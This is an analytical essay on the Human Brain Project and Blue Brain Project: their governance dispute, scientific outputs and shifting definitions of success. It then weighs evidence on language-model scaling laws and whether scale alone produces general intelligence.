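Thomas Skordas, the head of the Commission's Flagship programme, had said in July 2014 that officials monitored the projects closely and could intervene. According to Scientific American, however, the Commission began to mention governance problems at the project only after the open letter. Officials who read only reports on the platforms could easily have missed a conflict of interest, because it would not have delayed the software.

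### Six recommendations on the science

The mediators judged the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain" (quoted in World Economic Forum, *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project*, 2015) and made the same criticism of its promises about health. They also called the project visionary and fully supported its work on tools for organising and analysing brain data. Scientific American quotes their view that "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases had led to a "loss of scientific credibility".

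The mediators judged what the project could do with its time and money. They did not claim that simulating a human brain was impossible, and they ran no experiments that could have settled that question. Their first recommendation, quoted in Prospect's *Why we shouldn't map the brain*, was to set "concrete and achievable long-term objectives" that fitted the project's timetable and budget. Simulating a whole human brain did not fit, because nobody could say which measurements it required or how long they would take.

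According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), the mediators wanted the directors to break the proposed simulation into smaller, better-defined computing problems, each dealing with particular features of the brain's anatomy or function. This would give the project a clear way to tell when its work was failing, which it had lacked. A team building a whole brain can always say that it needs more data, but when a model of one circuit fails, managers can see the failure and change the model or stop the work.

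The table lists all six scientific recommendations, as Pipa and colleagues give them, next to the project's responses. The responses come from the project's slides, the Commission's statement and Pipa and colleagues.

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
| Set concrete long-term objectives that are achievable in the time available | A new framework agreement in October 2015, with a detailed two-year plan to follow |
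| Concentrate on fewer activities | Fewer and more clearly defined scientific goals |
| Develop complementary models at several scales, and the computing platforms to use them | "Co-design" projects, in which scientists and engineers specify tools together |
| Integrate cognitive and systems neuroscience | Four new projects |
| Spend part of the budget on open calls for outside research | The call that selected those four projects |
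| Communicate a sharper mission honestly | A new communication strategy |

The recommendation on models replaced the original idea of building upwards from cells with several kinds of model that could be checked against one another, some starting from cells and others from behaviour. It also gave the cognitive scientists a role beyond broadening the project's range of subjects, since they could specify the behaviour that the models had to explain.

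Pipa and colleagues write that the consortium "responded in full" to the recommendations. That is fair for the structural changes, which anyone can check, but harder to verify for honest communication. Their account also blurs the reasons for the dispute by attributing its lasting effects to early "perturbations, miscommunications, or misunderstandings", which does not describe directors funding their own groups.

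### The change of leadership

On 26 February 2015, before it had approved the mediators' final report, the board of directors voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee. Haueis and Slaby note that the board took over the duties of Markram, Frackowiak and Meier. Science|Business put the board's membership at 22, so a much larger group now shared the decisions that three people had controlled.

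Markram stayed in the project as a scientist but lost his place in its leadership. Scientific American reported that by the autumn the project's management had ordered him not to speak to the press, and that he had stopped attending internal meetings and sent a representative instead. Ebell, the new executive director, said that every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

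The board also set up a working group on governance that included directors of CERN, the European Space Agency and other large scientific organisations. Frégnac and Laurent had said the project should have been modelled on such institutions from the start. The group's design separated the leadership from a scientific advisory board, an ethics advisory board and an audit committee.

The project brought cognitive neuroscience back through a competition. It opened a call for systems and cognitive neuroscience on 15 May 2015, closed it on 3 July and announced four winners in the autumn. It planned to give them €8.9 million over two years, 10% of the €89 million planned for the core project in that period. Researchers who had lost their place in 2014 could apply to return, but they were not guaranteed selection.

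The critics were cautiously pleased. In September 2015, Mainen told Science|Business that things had gone "in the right direction but may not go far enough". He could not yet see whether the new board would change how the project worked. Dayan was waiting for the new framework agreement, which would show whether the managers had acted on a report they had accepted in full. He wanted it to explain how the project could provide a service useful to neuroscientists.

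The Commission signed that agreement on 30 October 2015. It said it was confident that the text answered the neuroscientists' concerns and committed to supporting the project until 2020. Marquardt said the project now had to "regain scientific and public confidence".

The next grant was still not certain. Scientific American (2015), in a story reprinted from *Nature*, reported that the project was assured of €89 million a year for three years. However, the project's slides show €89 million as the total for 24 months, and the money depended on a detailed proposal that the consortium had to submit by the end of 2015.

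## What the projects delivered and how success was scored

In October 2015, the month the Commission signed its new agreement with the Human Brain Project, Blue Brain published its best evidence for bottom-up simulation. Markram and colleagues' simulated block of about 31,000 neurons matched earlier experiments and also gave a result that experimenters could look for in living tissue. When the team changed the calcium level in the simulated fluid around the cells, the neurons switched sharply between firing together and firing much more independently.

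Both projects had closed by the end of 2024. They produced larger models, a detailed atlas, a clinical trial and an online research service, but no simulated human brain.

### Blue Brain's larger models

In 2024 Blue Brain released models of the rat hippocampus, which is important for memory, and of the area of rat cortex that handles touch. According to Blue Brain Project's *News and Press Releases*, they were the largest and most detailed models of those regions to date. Blue Brain's researchers and their collaborators described the models in four papers and reported what they learned from using them in six more. The cortex model has 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about 135 times as many neurons as the 2015 block. On the schedule Markram published in 2012, that size falls between the entries for 2011 (a million neurons) and 2014 (a whole rodent brain).

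Blue Brain could build at this size partly because it needed fewer hand-traced cells. In 2022 its researchers announced a way to generate the branching shapes of neurons with algebraic topology, a branch of mathematics that describes shapes by how their parts connect. A program can then fill a region with cells that nobody has traced, although it still needs real examples of each type. The team also added blood vessels and glia, the brain's supporting cells, and published a model of how synapses in the neocortex strengthen and weaken during learning.

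When it closed, the Blue Brain Project listed 14 scientific milestones and the papers behind each one. Most of the milestones are methods, such as growing dendrites mathematically or making simulation software faster. One is the validation of "the biological fidelity of digital brain tissue", which rests on three papers, two about the rat's touch cortex and one about its hippocampus.

The project's final product, however, was a model of the whole mouse brain, with detailed models for most regions and simplified ones for the less well-known areas. Some parts of the mouse model have their own papers, including a 2023 model of a circuit in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. But none of the 14 milestones is a comparison between the whole mouse model and a living mouse. The evidence that the method works and the evidence for its accuracy both come from small pieces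 of tissue.

### The atlas, the hippocampus and the epilepsy trial

The Human Brain Project's best-known result is its atlas, which Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific research director, described in 2023 as "a little bit like Google Maps, but for the brain". To make it, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, and scanned the slices. They used the arrangement of the cells to mark the borders of each area. The size and position of an area differ from person to person, so they mapped several brains and calculated, for each point, the probability that it belongs to a given area. There are now more than 200 of these maps.

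The maps let researchers see differences that an ordinary scan would blur. In one study that Pipa and colleagues describe, researchers compared the frontal poles, at the very front of the brain, of 73 people with depression and 73 healthy people. Microscopy had shown that the frontal pole consists of two areas. When the researchers laid the borders of those areas over the scans, they found that the two groups differed most in the inner area on the left side. The project's scientists also found six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex.

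The atlas shows where things are and contains no simulation. Amunts and her colleagues published one of its main components, BigBrain, a few months before the project began. BigBrain is a reconstruction of a single brain at nearly cellular resolution.

The project's largest cellular model is of CA1, part of the human hippocampus. Researchers wrote algorithms that use microscope images to lay out a region's cells at full scale and connect them. According to Scientific American, the model has around 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, or about 8,000 synapses per neuron. That is one neuron for every 17,000 in a human brain. Blue Brain's 2024 cortex model has about the same ratio.

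The medical work took another route. Some people with epilepsy don't respond to drugs but can have surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures start, if the surgeons can find it. Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille builds a model of each patient's brain to help them look:

1. Brain scans show the shape of the patient's brain and the main bundles of fibres between its regions, and from these the group builds a network.
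2. Each region gets a population model, a small set of equations that can tip into seizure-like activity.
3. Electrodes inside the patient's brain record real seizures.
4. A statistical method (Bayesian inference) searches for the settings of each region that best explain those recordings. The regions that turn out most prone to seizures are the likely source.

This is a form of brain simulation, but not a bottom-up one. Its equations can produce seizures from the start, so seizures don't have to emerge from detailed simulated cells. The model is also fitted to something measurable in the patient, which the critics had found missing from Markram's plan. Frégnac dates the software behind it, The Virtual Brain, to 2008, five years before the Human Brain Project. Pipa and colleagues call personalised models of this kind an "unforeseen" advance, so the project had not set out to achieve its strongest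 medical result.

A clinical trial called EPINOV, launched in June 2019, tests whether the models make surgery more successful. Scientific American reported that it had recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals, while Pipa and colleagues give 13 hospitals and call 356 the expected number. They were still waiting for the results when they finished their assessment in July 2024. Yet in the same paragraph they wrote that the trial had "validated" the approach, which it could not have done before reporting results. Even a model that always pointed to the right tissue would not help patients if surgeons would have found the same tissue without it.

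### Computers that work like neurons

Learning was hard to simulate because it takes hours or days. Pipa and colleagues write that a supercomputer typically needs several minutes to simulate one second of a large network at cellular resolution. At three minutes per simulated second, one day of learning would take six months to simulate.

Two neuromorphic machines offered a way around this. SpiNNaker, from Manchester, uses large numbers of small digital processors and runs at the same speed as biology. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons and runs about 10,000 times faster than biology, so a simulated day takes about nine seconds. SpiNNaker was the first machine to run a standard model of a small patch of cortex in real time, though groups using newer conventional hardware later matched it.

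Both machines existed before the Human Brain Project. The project paid for the software that turned them into services anyone could apply to use, and for a second generation of each. A company in Dresden now sells SpiNNaker's successor. The aim shifted as commercial AI grew. The original proposal did not mention AI, and according to Pipa and colleagues the engineers mainly wanted to model parts of the brain. By the end, much of the interest was in whether such chips could run AI programs with less energy.

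Other parts of the project did less well. The medical informatics platform, which lets hospitals jointly analyse patient records without the data leaving each site, got limited use. Pipa and colleagues judged the work on brain-inspired AI "quite fragmented" and found that the robotics was only partly connected to the brain models. They write that the early research on cognition, which the three directors cut in 2014, produced good papers but no major breakthroughs, mainly because the researchers made little use of the project's other resources.

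### EBRAINS

The project intended EBRAINS to solve this kind of fragmentation. A researcher can search its catalogue of data and models, open the atlas, take measurements for a chosen region and run a simulation on a remote supercomputer. The simulators work at different levels of detail. The Virtual Brain simulates whole brains as populations of neurons, NEST simulates large networks of simplified neurons, and NEURON and Arbor simulate cells with realistic branches.

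Researchers can also combine levels by simulating one region neuron by neuron in NEST while The Virtual Brain supplies the activity of the rest of the brain. This gives the detailed region outside signals, whose absence was one of Eve Marder's objections to modelling a column alone. It also takes less computation than simulating every cell in the brain.

By September 2023 EBRAINS had about 160 tools, more than 1,000 datasets and 8,475 users from about 1,500 institutions. The number of users has since passed 10,000. The user figures are hard to interpret because Pipa and colleagues call the 8,475 "returning users" in one place and "users" in another, and they warn that the count doesn't separate out people who logged in only once. They also want the platform to be easier to use.

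The databases did at least receive data, despite worries in 2014 that a boycott would leave them empty. Frégnac now asks the harder question of what fraction of Europe's neuroscience data has reached them, and nobody has published an answer.

EBRAINS still has only temporary funding. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep it running, then reopened the same call in June after talks with the project. The second application succeeded. The grant went to 59 institutions in 16 countries and, according to EBRAINS, runs from January 2024 to 31 December 2026. It comes to about €13 million a year, less than a third of the EU's average annual payment to the Human Brain Project.

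The Commission has planned a successor. The European Research Executive Agency's *RIs services to support health research, accelerate the green transition* sets out a €32 million call that closed on 16 June 2026. The call's title names EBRAINS, so there is little danger of a rival bid, but the 2023 rejection shows that the Commission can still turn an application down. Under the call's timetable, applicants were to hear the result in October 2026 and sign the grant in February 2027, at least a month after the current funding runs out.

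A smaller grant of €1.4 million, which EBRAINS dates from June 2026 to November 2027, pays for planning a permanent organisation. This would be a legal body owned by several countries, in full operation from 2029 to 2036. CORDIS describes the present funding as a mixture of EU projects and fees from national members. Meanwhile, EBRAINS reports new regions in the human atlas and an atlas of the developing mouse brain from 4 to 56 days after birth.

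### How the goal changed

In 2009 the announced goal was to simulate a human brain. Ten years later, in *The Human Brain Project*, Amunts and colleagues (2019), several of whom were leaders of the project, described its aims as understanding the brain, applying that knowledge to medicine and technology, and providing shared tools and data. They also wrote that there was still no comprehensive theory of how the brain processes information.

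By 2023 the consortium had rejected the original goal outright. In a paper that Frégnac quotes, it distinguished models built for a purpose, such as the epilepsy models, from a full digital copy of the brain, which it described as "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use". It kept the phrase "digital twin" for the purpose-built models. Frégnac objects that the public will take "twin" to mean a duplicate. Jirsa told *Nature* that year that scientists had "all the tools in hand to build a real digital brain twin". Whether that was true depends on which kind of model he meant.

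Blue Brain gave its final definition in its last year. The Blue Brain Project wrote in 2024 that "mission accomplished" meant overcoming most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically, along with parts of rat and human brains. It divided the obstacles into four "great challenges" and declared them all achieved:

- collecting and organising the world's neuroscience data
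- generating cells, connections and synapses from that data
- writing supercomputer software to do this for millions of neurons
- developing ways to use the models, for example to predict missing data or imitate experiments

A team could meet all four and still have a model that behaves nothing like a mouse.

| Year | Who set the measure | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Markram | A simulated human brain within ten years |
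| 2013 | The Human Brain Project's grant | Six computing platforms and, "ultimately", the brain's abilities |
| 2019 | The Human Brain Project's leaders | Better understanding of the brain and a shared infrastructure |
| 2023 | The Human Brain Project's consortium | Models for particular purposes, with no full copy |
| 2024 | Blue Brain | Methods for building model mouse brains |

A project can change its goal honestly. In 2015 the mediators told the Human Brain Project to choose objectives it could achieve, and it would have been foolish to ignore them. The new agreement came eight years before the project ended, so funders knew roughly what they were paying for. Blue Brain had also narrowed its ambitions from human to mouse well before it closed. But reaching a revised goal doesn't show that the original was reasonable, and declaring "mission accomplished" makes the original easy to forget.

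### Two verdicts on ten years

The Commission published a strongly positive assessment of the Human Brain Project on 19 September 2024. Pipa and colleagues wrote that the project had established a new paradigm of "digital neuroscience" and a new culture of collaboration between disciplines.

The Commission's digital department appointed a panel of five experts who had taken part in earlier reviews of the project, and Commission officials assisted them. The panel drew on the project's reports and brochures, Commission reviews, and interviews with consortium members, of whom it names Amunts and two other leading scientists. The experts knew the project far better than newcomers would have, but they had also helped to steer it, and an outside critic might have asked different questions.

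Pipa and colleagues' best-known statistic is that the project exceeded its targets on nine of 15 performance indicators. The highest-scoring indicators counted the institutions that used EBRAINS and those that contributed data and models to it. They don't list the other six indicators or say by how much the project missed them. A score above 100% also depends on how high the target was. More importantly, the highest-scoring indicators measure how widely people use a service, so they would have looked just as good if simulating a brain had turned out to be impossible.

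The project's other totals are respectable for a large research programme, but they could also describe one that had never promised to simulate a brain. The project produced more than 3,000 publications, including 2,250 journal articles, and 12 start-up companies. Its researchers filed 92 patents, of which 12 have been granted and about 35 await a decision. The assessment doesn't account for the other 45 or so. The 12 granted patents cover only nine inventions, because some inventions were patented in more than one country. Reviewers identified 35 results that might have commercial uses and thought seven had clear potential to become sustainable businesses.

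Pipa and colleagues come closest to addressing the original promise in their chapter on simulation. They recall that the proposal aimed to build models "starting from the mouse up to the human brain" and to use experiments to expose gaps in the data. They praise the project for combining several scales at once, but they don't report how far it progressed from mouse to human.

The assessment's admissions about what remains undone are more persuasive than its praise because they come from a friendly panel. The virtual brain models "currently lack the capacity" to represent functions such as cognition. Work on linking the smallest scale of the brain to behaviour is "still in its early phase". Most researchers don't have the resources to simulate large models cell by cell. The assessment concludes that the brain was a formidable challenge in 2013 and remains one.

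Frégnac published his verdict in November 2023, ten months earlier. He found the results disappointing for the money and wrote that simulating the full brain "remains a target that is out of reach". He praised the atlases and the simulations and said the technology had made remarkable progress, but he thought the ideas driving neuroscience and neuromorphic computing were largely unchanged. The panel saw a new paradigm, but he wrote that the promised break with the past "remains to be demonstrated".

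Neither side had the evidence to settle it. Frégnac points out that nobody had published an independent study of how collaborations in the field changed over the ten years. Such a study could show whether the project created a new community or mainly funded groups that already worked together. His impression is that a few groups close to the leadership stayed throughout while others came and went.

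Frégnac's most important criticism is that the project had no "common evaluation grid" to follow progress from start to finish, because it redefined many of its objectives along the way and the Commission often replaced its reviewers between phases. He also thinks performance indicators suit industrial projects better than basic research, where results can take years to publish.

The panel's long experience with the project answers only the complaint about changing reviewers. A grid also requires asking the same questions at each review. By 2015, experimenters had characterised about 20 of the 1,941 kinds of connection in Blue Brain's block of cortex. If the Human Brain Project had picked a few brain regions in 2013 and reported every two years how many of their connection types had been measured, and how well its models predicted those measured next, anyone could have seen whether the project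 was getting closer to simulating a brain. This would have been worth knowing even if the answer was embarrassing. EBRAINS could have had its own indicators.

Frégnac's paper also has limits. He says that he did not use the project's platforms or evaluate its products, and that he concentrated on disappointments because people learn more from failure. His judgement that a full simulation is out of reach rests on scientific argument, mainly that nobody knows which details matter. Like the panel, he did not measure how far away a full simulation is.

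Other scientists judged the project by what they wanted from it. Fred Wolf, a theoretical physicist in Göttingen who left after signing the open letter, told *Nature* that ten years should have produced a conceptual breakthrough. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, defended gathering data when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain, and he considers EBRAINS a valuable tool. Both opinions are reasonable, but neither helps determine whether the 2009 promise was sound. The record is fairly clear that it was not, since the date passed, the project's successors called the goal unachievable, and the models that proved most useful were of other kinds.

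### Brain simulation with a measured connectome

The best recent test of what makes a brain simulation work comes from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) simulated the fly's central brain using its complete connectome, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every neuron was the same simple leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The connections came from electron microscope images, and predictions of each neuron's chemical messenger determined whether its synapses excite or inhibit. That left only one number to adjust, the strength per synapse.

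When the team switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model predicted which neurons in between would respond and which would trigger feeding. The team tested predictions in live flies by using light to activate neurons, and many held up. The model also did well on a second behaviour, antenna grooming. In 2009, IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody had simulated the sugar response. Doing so took another 15 years because the wiring was not yet known.

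The model leaves out the shape of the neurons, their spontaneous activity and the hormones that change how hungry a fly is, and it doesn't learn. Feeding and grooming are also fairly direct reactions, so the model's success with them is only weak evidence that it could reproduce more flexible behaviour.

In another 2024 study, *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types that help the fly see motion. A connectome doesn't include the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so they estimated these by training the network to detect motion. The resulting activity agreed with experiments from 26 earlier studies. Much of this agreement came from tuning to a known output, which Marder had found missing from Markram's plan, and the wiring kept the solution close to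 the real one.

Mouse simulations are in the opposite position, with plenty of computing power but no complete map of neural connections. In November 2025, a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons with realistic branches and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions, and each second of activity took about 32 seconds to calculate. The team had good data on cell types and the pathways between regions, but had to infer which individual neurons connect.

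| Model | Neurons | Source of the wiring | What it has been checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's rat cortex, 2015 | About 31,000 | Rules based on cell shape and position | Electrical recordings |
| Fruit fly's central brain, 2024 | More than 125,000 | Complete connectome | Feeding and grooming in live flies |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | About 9 million | Inferred from cell types and regional pathways | Mainly computing performance |

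The Fugaku run also gives a check on Markram's computing estimate. Fugaku's speed is a little under half an exaflop, about the minimum that his 2012 figures implied for a whole human brain. At the same cost per neuron, a human brain is about 9,600 times larger than this model, so one second of its activity would take

9,600 × 32 seconds ≈ 307,000 seconds

or about three and a half days, even if the memory were large enough. Markram's figure was for running a simulation at all and did not promise real time, so it wasn't simply wrong. But a brain that takes days to live through a second would be of little use for studying learning.

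These results mostly support the critics who wanted data first. The fly model used measured connections and very crude neurons, yet it predicted behaviour, which Blue Brain never attempted with its far more detailed tissue model. This fits Seung's argument about wiring. The results support Markram on one point, because biologists mapped the fly's whole brain without a particular hypothesis to test, and the map proved useful for testing many.

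The comparison isn't conclusive, because wiring varies much more between individual mammals than between individual flies. Many fly neurons can be individually identified from one animal to the next, so researchers can learn a lot about every fly from a single connectome. Blue Brain bet that rules could replace a measured wiring map, and the fly offers a fairer test of that idea than any mammal does. Researchers could discard the fly's measured connections, generate substitutes from the shape and position of its cells as Blue Brain did, and see whether the simulated fly still extends its mouthparts in response to sugar.

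## What the scaling-alone claim says and what the evidence shows

Like Markram's promise, the argument that scaling will produce general intelligence has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. It contains three claims:

- The loss claim: pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, falls by a predictable amount as developers add computation, data and size.
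- The abilities claim: useful abilities appear as the loss falls.
- The scaling-alone claim: more scale is enough to reach general intelligence, without new ideas.

Many researchers accept the loss claim and much of the abilities claim but reject the scaling-alone claim. A good chart of falling loss can therefore make the whole argument look better supported than it is.

### What a scaling law predicts

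In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a test text, then average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. That average is the loss, also known as log-perplexity.

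A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, and a model that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased a model's size, data and computation. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this formula:

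L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however good the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data.

DeepMind's best-known model from this work, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For those values the formula gives

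1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

and for ten times as many of both it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so this improvement requires about 100 times as much computation. The table includes another step of the same size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Predicted loss | Amount above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
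| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the distance to the floor, so the gains keep coming but get smaller.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so the second row already extrapolates the formula more than fortyfold. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got a floor of about 1.82 instead of 1.69, though the curve kept the same general shape.

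Even so, AI developers can train a series of small models, fit a curve and check it against a larger model before they spend much more money. Blue Brain had nothing like this. Markram's chart of growing models gave a date for each size but no measured quantity that improved from one size to the next.

But the formula has no term for abilities. A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the model in effect chooses among about 6 equally likely tokens instead of about 7. Nobody can tell from those numbers whether the larger model can prove a theorem or find a bug.

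### From lower loss to useful abilities

Getting better at prediction could plausibly give a model other abilities. The best way to predict the next token after "17 × 24 =" is to do the multiplication, and the best way to predict the next line of a proof or the output of a computer program is to work it out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), takes this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the field's many techniques are "mostly harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

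Considerable evidence supports him. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Raschka stresses that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

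Ivanov's LessWrong post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It uses their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A linear formula using only pretraining loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. That is a close fit for models ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, though some of the fit was to be expected, since there were only 19 models and both loss and scores improved over time.

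Loss alone does not determine how capable a model is, though. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If those scores are on Epoch's index, as their size suggests, the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the index's recent rate. Ivanov gives an extreme example of the opposite failure, a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss, because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero.

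Nobody can predict which abilities will come next, either. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

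Blue Brain's simulated cortex only ever produced electrical activity, while AI models have repeatedly acquired new abilities as their loss fell. The AI models' record is good evidence that they will gain more abilities, but much weaker evidence that they will gain any particular one, including whatever abilities general intelligence requires.

Critics have often misjudged those abilities too. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns about the neural networks of the time and warned that the method "may well be approaching a wall". One was that such systems could not learn an idea from a definition. A person who is told that "schmister", a word Marcus invented, means a sister over 10 and under 21 can use it correctly right away. Another was that the systems could not represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave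 Mary". He also cited an experiment on 16 models that answered questions about a passage of text. Adding a distracting sentence to the passage cut their average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

Current chatbots easily handle the examples about schmisters and John's promises. They are still neural networks, trained with far more data and computation than the systems Marcus described, so he was wrong about how long those limits would last. His broader conclusion was that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence, and the schmister example can't settle whether that is true.

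### Who thinks scale is enough

People who argue for scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Kube Dojo's *The Scaling Laws* calls it the "philosophical backdrop to the scaling-law era". Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision. He concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because researchers' attempts to build human knowledge into their programs kept losing to simpler methods that could use more computation.

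This is weaker than the scaling-alone claim, because someone still has to invent the general methods. Sutton does not seem to think the present ones are enough. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models were a dead end, because they learn to imitate what people write, not from the consequences of their own actions.

The heads of AI companies come closer to the claim. In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "The intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described what he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, that clever techniques matter far less than a few inputs, such as computation, plenty of good data and a training objective that developers can keep scaling up.

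In his 2025 talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan named scaling laws as the key driver of progress and applied them to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a listener's summary, *Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in December 2025. He thought scaling current systems would be at least a key part of general intelligence and might be all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

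These people all run companies that raise money to buy computers, which gives them a reason to believe that computing power is what matters. They also have data that outsiders lack. Their claims are less absolute than critics sometimes suggest. Researchers still have to find a "training objective" that scales, and Altman's "train and run" covers much more than pretraining.

Ilya Sutskever helped to build the case for scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist, then left to found Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described an age of research that lasted until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His interests are the opposite of Altman's, since his company has less computing power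 than OpenAI and has to compete on ideas.

Academic opinion was also sceptical. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a panel report on the future of AI research. The panel had surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield general intelligence.

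The survey is good evidence of what researchers believed at the time, and it shows that the scaling-alone claim was not a consensus. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because most forecasts made around then turned out too low and academics rarely get to train the largest models. The question also did not define "current approaches". Models that reason at length before answering had only just appeared, and respondents who counted them as current may have pictured a very different future from those who didn't.

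Another criticism is that the claim cannot be checked. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that promises about general intelligence are so vague and distant that they are nearly impossible to verify now, and that this helps keep investment flowing. The complaint about definitions is fair. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the goal as a system that can perform all human intellectual tasks, while Marcus wrote of "human-like flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems", so a model might meet one standard and fail the other.

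But the argument rests on statements by industry leaders, not on measurements of models. It can show that their promises are vague, but not that they are false. It also doesn't apply to the loss claim, which anyone with a test text and access to the model's probabilities can check.

### OpenAI's loss record

Until late 2026, outsiders had little data from the leading companies on whether pretraining was still improving. In early 2025, the common view was that it had stalled. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning at run time instead.

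On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining, before any further training) back to GPT-3.5. The losses were all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

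Under a standard scaling law, a company that multiplies its computation by the same factor every year would instead see a smaller gain each time. In the table above, one hundredfold increase cuts the loss by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06. To speed up the fall sevenfold, a company needs much faster growth in computation, better methods, or both. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, the record shows that pretraining is still producing gains, but not whether loss is following any particular scaling law.

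Some of the apparent speed-up might come from how OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact. One concern is that OpenAI tested its models on code and now trains them on more code than before. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. Ivanov's results also weigh against the worry about code, because the type of test text (code, web pages or a miscellaneous mix) made little difference for open models.

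Another problem is that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 800 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. Both have a total loss of 800, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second looks worse. A change like that could have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerated the later bend in the line.

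The same effect makes it hard to compare companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time, so the improvement is not limited to OpenAI, but the two companies' numbers can't be compared directly.

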